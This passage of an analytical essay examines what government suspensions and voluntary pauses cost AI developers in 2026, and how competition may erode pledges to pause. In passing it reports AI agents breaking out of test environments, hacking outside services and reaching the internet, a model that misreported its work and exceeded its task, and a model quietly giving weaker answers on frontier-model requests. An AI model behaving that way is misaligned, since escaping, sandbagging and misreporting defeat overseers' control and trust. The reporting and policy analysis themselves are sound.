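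The percentages are unreliable. The 0% for GLM conflicts with the same article's daily counts, which show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or nearly 2% of the total. GLM's real gain was therefore closer to five points than 6.7. The shares of the eight vendors the article tracks total almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves no room for Alibaba's Qwen models, though Forkast attributes 13.9% of OpenRouter's tokens to them. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* gives OpenRouter's total for the week to 15 June as 47.1 trillion tokens, far above the 29 trillion in the table. The listed vendors' shares are probably too high, though the direction of the changes may well be right.

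Other reports attribute a much larger shift to the suspension. *The Undercut*, by aicentral, claims that American firms' use of Chinese AI surged during the suspension, when they discovered that cheaper models were good enough. The original data, which CNBC published on 7 July and Human Progress excerpted, suggest that the suspension is unlikely to be the main cause. Chinese models had taken more than 30% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens in every week since 8 February, four months before Fable 5 existed, with a high of 46%. The average for the previous 12 months was 11%. The share kept climbing after Fable 5 came back, reaching 58% by mid-July according to Fortune (2026), though that figure may not be directly comparable with CNBC's.

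Price explains the trend better. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, an OpenRouter analyst told CNBC, according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5 was at the far end of that range. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a million tokens of its output cost $50, against $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The best-known customer to leave Anthropic that month was Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) gives cost, not the suspension, as Lindy's reason.

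OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates its annualised revenue at $140 million in July. At a fee of about 5%, that means customers spend around $2.8 billion a year through it across all vendors, or about 4% of Anthropic's revenue. People who use a marketplace to compare models are also the most likely to switch for a lower price. Shares of tokens can also differ from shares of spending, because a developer who moves a task from Fable 5 to a model at a tenth of the price may use just as many tokens and pay far less.

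### What customers paid

Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment to more than 70,000 American businesses, publishes the share of them that pay each AI developer. It recorded no exodus from Anthropic:

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |

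Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gives the baseline for May, and its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives the June figures. Anthropic gained 2.5 points in May and 1.4 in June, so the suspension may have slowed its growth a little. But the monthly gains kept shrinking after Fable 5 returned, to 1.1 points in July and 0.3 in August. The measure would also still count a firm as a customer if it kept its subscription but moved half its work elsewhere, and few firms cancel a contract over an interruption of less than three weeks.

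The Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable 5, and has since rebounded. Refunds could have added to the cost, but Anthropic mentions none in either of its two statements on the suspension.

In the month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. If the same share applied to all of Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion a year, the model earned about $20 million a day. The direct loss from 18 and a half days without it would then be roughly $375 million, or about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

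The true figure could easily be lower. Customers who fell back on Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic, and Ramp thinks its sample overstates Fable 5's popularity because it leans towards technology firms. The true figure could also be higher, since the 11.4% was measured after the suspension, which may have reduced it. Without the interruption, more firms might have built Fable 5 into their work during the weeks when it had no new competitor.

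Several other factors also weakened demand, though. Ramp's economist blames the price, which he puts at about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In launch week, developers discovered that Fable 5 quietly gave weaker answers to some requests about building frontier models, and Anthropic apologised. After the suspension, Fable 5 returned with a more intrusive classifier. Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July, and businesses were soon spending more on it than on Fable 5.

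### The rival that was also held back

GPT-5.6 was the product best placed to win Fable 5's customers, but OpenAI did not introduce it until late June, when most of the suspension had passed. At the government's request, OpenAI first limited access to what it called "a small group of trusted partners," about 20 organisations, while objecting that such oversight should not become the long-term default. It released the model to the public on 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned.

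This restriction delayed a release, but existing customers could go on using GPT-5.5. Still, it held OpenAI back somewhat, so Anthropic probably lost less than it would have against an unrestricted GPT-5.6. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion. The Financial Times credits the July launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that the model was a significant competitor. Fable 5 was back on sale by then, so its absence can't explain much of the rise.

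Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans and charge for it by use. On 20 July it instead made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) attributes this to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, which a rival had released within the previous two weeks. No one has clearly traced an effect this large to the suspension.

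On this evidence, the suspension probably cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars in sales and slowed its growth for a month. It may also account for one to three points of OpenRouter traffic, but not for the move to Chinese models, which began months earlier. This is a mild penalty for a leading developer, and a suspension in other circumstances would probably do more damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it, and Anthropic could offer customers a strong older model. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp figures that Willison (2026) quotes. By the same arithmetic, losing that model for as long would have cost about $920 million, not counting the effect on customers who would have had to rebuild work that depended on it.

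### Why an ordered stop costs less than a chosen one

A firm that withdraws its own product signals to customers that it no longer trusts the product. Anthropic, however, was able to insist that Fable 5 was safe. It also apologised for the disruption and promised to restore access as soon as it could, so customers who believed it had little reason to avoid the model afterwards. *Quantitative Analysis* describes developers on the forums Hacker News and Reddit as angry at the government and sympathetic to Anthropic in the first days. They turned against the company later, most sharply when the model returned with tighter limits and a new billing scheme.

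An order also changes who takes the blame inside the company. An executive who shuts down a profitable model on a suspicion has to defend the decision to investors, perhaps for years if the suspicion proves wrong. Nobody at Anthropic had to make that decision, so the episode can't show whether the competitive penalty would have deterred them.

In other ways an order is worse for the firm than a voluntary stop. Anthropic could not warn its customers, keep serving its American users or switch off only the disputed functions, all of which it could have considered if the decision had been its own. It also could not say when the model would return. A firm that stops voluntarily can announce a return date, which gives customers a reason to wait, although it may then feel pressure to restart on that date even if it has not found the fault.

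The way the order came about could also discourage openness. Amazon's researchers reported a weakness, and within about a day the government had removed a competitor to some of the models that Amazon sells. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted this, and as a large investor in Anthropic it stood to lose from it. But developers who expect a bug report to end in a recall may be less willing to let outsiders test their models, and rivals may be more eager to send reports. Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. It argued that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

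### What buyers did about it

The immediate advice to customers was to stop relying on a single model. Greenberg Traurig told clients to list every tool that could call a restricted model, including tools that automatically adopt a vendor's newest model, and to plan a substitute. It also warned that switching in a hurry might break a company's promises to its own customers about data or testing. Shen found developers and businesses in many countries reassessing their dependence on American technology. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have an obvious appeal to these buyers because no government can recall them.

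Ramp's data show much less change in what American firms bought. Its heaviest AI spenders were already using several vendors before the suspension. The share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms offering many models, including open ones, rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a point a month. It continued to rise at roughly that pace, gaining 0.2 points in July and reaching 6.4% in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In June, 93% of the businesses on these platforms also paid Anthropic, so most were adding a second source of AI while keeping the first.

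However, Ramp's customers are American businesses, and the order was aimed at foreigners. Foreign companies learned in June that a US official could cut them off from a model within an evening, over a dispute they had no part in. If the episode permanently changed anyone's buying, it most likely changed theirs, and neither Ramp's index nor CNBC's figures for US companies would show that.

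## Voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided more than once to withhold a model or stop training one, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Both companies kept selling their existing products during these pauses. Claude Fable 5 is not an example of a voluntary pause, because Anthropic did not choose to switch it off.

The pauses affected different stages of a model's development. *Pretraining*, the longest and most expensive stage, gives a model its basic abilities by training it on a very large amount of data. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) then improves the model using feedback on its attempts at tasks. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the lead a company could have lost during each pause, calculated by multiplying the pause's length by 14 points a year, the rate at which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises.

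| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Frontier's rise in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from February | Release of Mythos-class models | Sales of other Claude models | About 4 months | 4.7 points |
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Other research, customer products | 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | Start date not disclosed | – |
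| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of frontier models | Customer products | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| OpenAI, from September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | – |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, sales | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 points |

### Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos

In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X about the longest of these pauses. He said the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

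His estimate is plausible. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, led OpenAI's best model by only 0.8 points at the end of July. If Anthropic already had an equally capable model in February, it would have been about five and a half points ahead, or nearly five months, and the wait would have used up most of that lead. But Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime, in which case it had a smaller lead in February and lost less by waiting. The delay would also have set Anthropic back less if its own researchers were using the model while customers waited.

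### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI's first pause that summer affected only its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This was close to a shutdown, since people were already using the model.

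A larger slowdown followed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran code during training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tightened security and extended its monitoring.

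OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the slowdown was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." The Insider, citing the Guardian, reports in *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* that the company announced the slowdown on 18 August but would not say when it had begun or when work would return to its normal pace.

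OpenAI had a separate worry about Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure environments and delayed parts of its development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had restarted its largest RL run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments. Astra reached customers in September.

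Restricting one model may barely slow a company down. In the week after 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question and that the total fell by only about 2%. The earlier two-week pause disrupted work more, and OpenAI reports a sharp decline in computing for RL while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

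OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it did not quantify either. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) does estimate one continuing expense, reporting that the systems that watch OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour use roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference they monitor. The company may lose two weeks of training only once, but it pays for monitoring every day, an expense that a rival with weaker safeguards avoids.

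Competitors were free to continue while OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July, near the start of the slowdown. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to halt AI development altogether, according to The Insider. OpenAI announced its much narrower measures a week later.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had agents try to break out of its research systems. Some succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws to escape their test environments, move between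 systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, but the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had not verified its fixes to the safeguards on its products, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This pause may have set OpenAI back more than its length suggests because it also restricted the tools its researchers use. By mid-August, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, AI agents worked 3.1 standard working days for every day of human labour. Older models could have done some of that work, but probably not all.

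Anthropic kept releasing models. It launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training and ten days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower progress across the industry. It released Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the same day news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI's tests had found GPT-6.1 Astra to be more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

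The trade-off was probably smaller than it sounds. A coding assistant that misreports its work is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. It also planned to train the shelved model further and use it for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it would not lose everything it had spent. The decision was still awkward, because it came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the same day that a rival launched a model.

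### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model's parameters better against theft and do more work on alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

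Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it could better detect misuse. It began a trial rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety research but not to make later models more capable. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Amodei expects them to recover some, but not most, of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January.

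Amodei called six weeks "very substantial," because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Based on figures from the end of July, six weeks was twice Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

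### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe the risks to its business in a filing called an S-1. The filing, dated 26 October, has 93 pages of risk factors, several of which describe a competitive disadvantage. In a passage that Tech Trenches quotes, the company warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic also disclosed in the S-1 that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month.

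Anthropic's draft IPO filing, which Reuters reviewed in September, explains why delays might be expensive. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic ties its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, to new models and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as an inherent part of staying at the frontier. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also finds a claim in the filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development by itself and wants the whole industry to slow down. Yet Anthropic had already delayed its next model on its own, which suggests that it will accept a short delay but not an open-ended one.

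Another risk factor makes stopping alone look less attractive. A serious accident with any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's business, even if Anthropic's own models cause no harm, according to the passage quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In the two-firm model, this is the risk a firm still faces if it stops while its rival continues.

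Risk factors are weak evidence of how large these costs will be. Companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list what could go wrong and seldom say how likely it is. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes that companies going public commonly disclose long lists of risks. But a false statement in an S-1 can create legal liability, and for this reason even Tech Trenches, which doubts Anthropic's motives, accepts that the company delayed something.

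### Revenue and share prices

The pauses have had no obvious effect on revenue so far. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. That was slow growth for Anthropic, but thezvi attributes it to customers' dislike of several recent models, data retention rules for Fable and the strength of Astra. OpenAI's revenue grew quickly in the same quarter, even though the company was restricting its training.

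This is expected, because a pause in training can reduce revenue only once the next model is late. The delay to Anthropic's pretraining is unlikely to affect sales before 2027, and even then it will be hard to tell how many customers would have bought the model had it arrived on time. The delay of Mythos could have reduced sales sooner, but Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that a few months of lost sales would be hard to detect.

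Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors did not expect it to do serious damage. They were up about 7% in the morning, according to Tech Trenches, and 11.4%, at $102.34, by early afternoon, according to Profile. The shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering at $83.

But several other things could have moved the price. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Anyone who had read the S-1 a month before already knew about the delay. Amodei's essay also contained good news for the business. Mynavi News (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude was speeding up the work. The rise therefore suggests,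 at most, that investors did not expect the delay to be a disaster. It doesn't show that they approved of it, or even that they thought it would cost nothing.

### GPT-4o and Cruise

Withdrawing a product that people already use has drawbacks that a pause in training avoids, as two earlier cases show. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from its ChatGPT app. Many users had built their work around GPT-4o, and some had grown emotionally attached to its manner. They complained loudly, and within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying subscribers.

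OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o almost at once, even though it had offered a newer model in its place. No safety alarm had prompted the removal. A company that suspected its most popular model was dangerous would face at least as much pressure to keep it available, and might have no comparable replacement. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could not provoke such a protest, because no customer had used it. The pressure can also fade. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

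Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), suffered a much larger loss. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise voluntarily stopped its driverless service across the country.

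Its main rival, Waymo, kept operating. That August, California had allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, so they had been competing closely. By the end of October 2024, Waymo was providing more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Cruise had returned to a few cities with human safety drivers but had not restored its driverless service. In December GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

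The suspension was not the only cause. Cruise had lost the trust of regulators, its chief executive had resigned and it had laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM might have lost patience with Cruise's spending anyway. But the suspension harmed Cruise in ways that a two-week pause in training cannot harm an AI developer. Cruise's revenue stopped while it still had a fleet to pay for, riders moved to a working alternative, and it needed permission to return. The public also knew exactly what had gone wrong, whereas an AI developer that pauses training can repair a problem before most customers know it exists.

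### Did the pauses serve as marketing?

Sceptics think the AI companies have received too much credit for delays that did them little harm. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and then delayed a training run that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. It listed the delay as a risk in its S-1, while Amodei's essay presented it as an example of responsibility. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers had already dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share offering. Amodei's call for legislation adds to the suspicion. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that such rules would protect the large developers that can afford to comply.

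A company can also delay or withhold a model for ordinary commercial reasons unrelated to caution. In late 2024 Bloomberg and The Information reported that the leading developers were disappointed by their recent large training runs, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for that year and then dropped the date from its website. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead said that the model worked well but Anthropic found it more profitable to use it to improve a smaller one. If a company later attributes such a delay to safety, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it gave anything up.

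Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but at other times does not or has no real choice. The timing of several pauses also fits poorly with a publicity campaign. OpenAI announced its August slowdown after the two-week pause was over, and had to explain an embarrassing security failure to justify the slowdown. In September it stopped training while its main rival was releasing new models.

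The marketing theory explains Anthropic's November delay better than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had no incident to explain, and its chief executive announced the delay in an essay promoting a political programme. But a pause that helps with marketing can also make systems safer. During its September pause, which lasted only 11 days, OpenAI found working escape routes from its research systems to the internet. A company that expects customers or investors to reward a pause has more reason to take one, but also a reason to choose the kind that costs it least.

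## Anthropic's pledge to pause and selection against firms that would stop

Anthropic and OpenAI decided on each of their 2026 pauses individually. Anthropic had made a broader promise in September 2023, to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends on its lead over competitors. Some writers on AI would expect such a change because they think competition shrinks firms that are willing to stop or pushes them to drop that policy.

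### The promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. It defined these as disasters caused directly by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level required. It would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models reached a level whose safeguards it did not yet have in place.

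The pledge mainly covered training and release. Anthropic said its partners would keep access to their existing models during a pause, which would have protected most of its current revenue. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. If a model already on sale proved more dangerous than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers, but it expected to withdraw models completely only in rare cases.

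In a footnote to its 2023 rules, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such risks. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the rules "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps their most notable aspect.

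The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added a stricter promise about shutdowns. If a deployed model needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic could not provide even temporary ones, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one instead. The policy also added a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The loss test in the two-firm model uses the same reasoning. Both passages remained in the May 2025 version, the last before the rewrite.

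Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the company's general promise to pause with narrower ones, which apply only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

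Neither promise applies when Anthropic has a close rival with weak safeguards, which is when stopping is hardest. In July 2026 its lead was about three weeks, so it could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody would soon catch up. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of the 2024 promise to withdraw a deployed model.

Anthropic kept some checks on its use of the competition argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with those rivals. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its safety policy, must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. The July version of its *Responsible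 Scaling Policy* keeps that sentence, though the changelog describes the addition as mostly a clarification.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Anthropic justified the rewrite with the familiar argument that if one developer stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

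*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some of them conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

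The critics seem right about what Anthropic originally promised. It wrote the first policy with rivals in mind and said that their risks would not excuse its own. However, the rewrite was less sudden than many headlines suggested. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, had published each change, and had said in 2024 that a rival's carelessness might lead it to lower its requirements.

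Dropping the pledge may still have made a joint stop harder, because firms in an assurance game need confidence in each other. Anthropic abandoned its promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice, so rivals have less reason to rely on its next one. thezvi phrases the critics' question as "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI allowed for careless rivals in its own rules ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It sets itself four conditions:

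- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's.

This clause changes how strong OpenAI's safeguards have to be, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 changes when it promises to delay. OpenAI still requires safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, and at the "Critical" level it also requires them during development. Its clause is narrower in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 footnote, because it applies only after a rival has released a system, while the footnote would have let Anthropic act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold.

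The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it might not prevent a general decline in safeguards. If every other developer had a similar clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. Each could stay slightly stricter than the least careful developer and claim, perhaps correctly, that its own change added little risk. They could all end up with safeguards not much better than that developer's.

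The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework does not commit OpenAI to any safety practice. An internal group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 version.

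### How competition could select against stopping

Anthropic changed its policy because it expected to fall behind its rivals if it didn't. The selection argument extends this to the whole industry. Developers differ in how readily they would stop, and those that do stop grow more slowly, at least for a while. Investors put more money into the firms whose next model is on schedule, and customers buy the product that is available. Governments may also switch suppliers, as when the Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to allow certain military uses. The firms that are willing to stop therefore become a smaller part of the industry, unless they give up the policy first.

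Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a related argument about AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He points out that natural selection can act on non-living things, provided they vary, traits carry over from one generation to the next, and some variants spread better than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones and keep those that serve companies and armed forces best. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that gain influence at people's expense, even if some developers try to prevent it.

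Firms can meet the conditions for selection, because their willingness to stop varies from firm to firm, persists from year to year through staff and written rules, and may affect how fast they grow.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition can weaken the people who might want to call a halt. Companies and states that hand work over to AI can outcompete those that keep people in the same roles. As institutions come to need fewer workers, soldiers and taxpayers, ordinary people lose much of their leverage over them. Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to influence governments. If this is right, a firm that refuses to stop gains market share and more influence over whether the law will ever require it to stop.

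Both works are theoretical, and neither measures whether cautious AI developers actually lose ground.

### From half the market to a quarter

Suppose the firms willing to stop have half the market, and that in each period their size relative to the other firms falls by 10%. After one period they are 0.9 times as large as the others, so their share is 0.9/1.9, or 47.4%. After n periods it is 0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ), which is about 26% when n is 10. The table compares this with two milder cases:

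| Loss of relative size | Share after 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every period | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| 10% in every period, half of it soon recovered | 44% | 37% | 26% |
| 10% in every fifth period | 47% | 45% | 40% |

Firms willing to pause can lose market share even while they grow. If they grow by 35% a period and the others grow by 50%, their size relative to the others falls by 10% each period. After ten periods they are 20 times their original size but have lost almost half their market share. Their managers might see no problem until the firms could no longer afford to train a competitive model.

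The 10% penalty is an invented figure, and the penalties observed so far look smaller. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 cost Anthropic roughly 0.6% of a year's revenue. Even if each stop like that permanently reduced the relative size of the firms willing to stop by 0.6%, their share would fall to 26% only after about 175 stops. But some stops cost far more, as Cruise's suspension probably did.

### Losing the firm or losing the policy

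In the table, firms keep their policy and lose market share, whereas Anthropic gained market share and changed its policy. Suppose that in each period a tenth of the firms still willing to pause, measured by size, drop the policy, and that no firm's growth slows. After ten periods, the firms that still have the policy hold about 17% of the market, or about 8% if the 10% growth penalty also applies.

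When a careful firm disappears, its safety teams break up and its customers and chips go to other firms. A firm that drops its policy still has all of these and could adopt the policy again if its rivals did the same. But a policy can disappear much faster than a company. Anthropic removed its general promise in one day, even though it wrote in version 3.0 of the policy that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen." Evidence that firms lose little from short pauses may therefore not be enough to save such promises, because managers act on the losses they expect.

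A company can drop a written promise to pause and still be willing to stop. Anthropic's longest known delay, of its Mythos models, began in the same month that it dropped the pledge, and in November it postponed its next large training run. It made both decisions unilaterally, and version 3.0 probably did not require either. So far, competition seems to have weakened the advance commitment more than the practice. But a company can abandon a practice without telling anyone, which it cannot do with a public promise.

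### Does the evidence fit?

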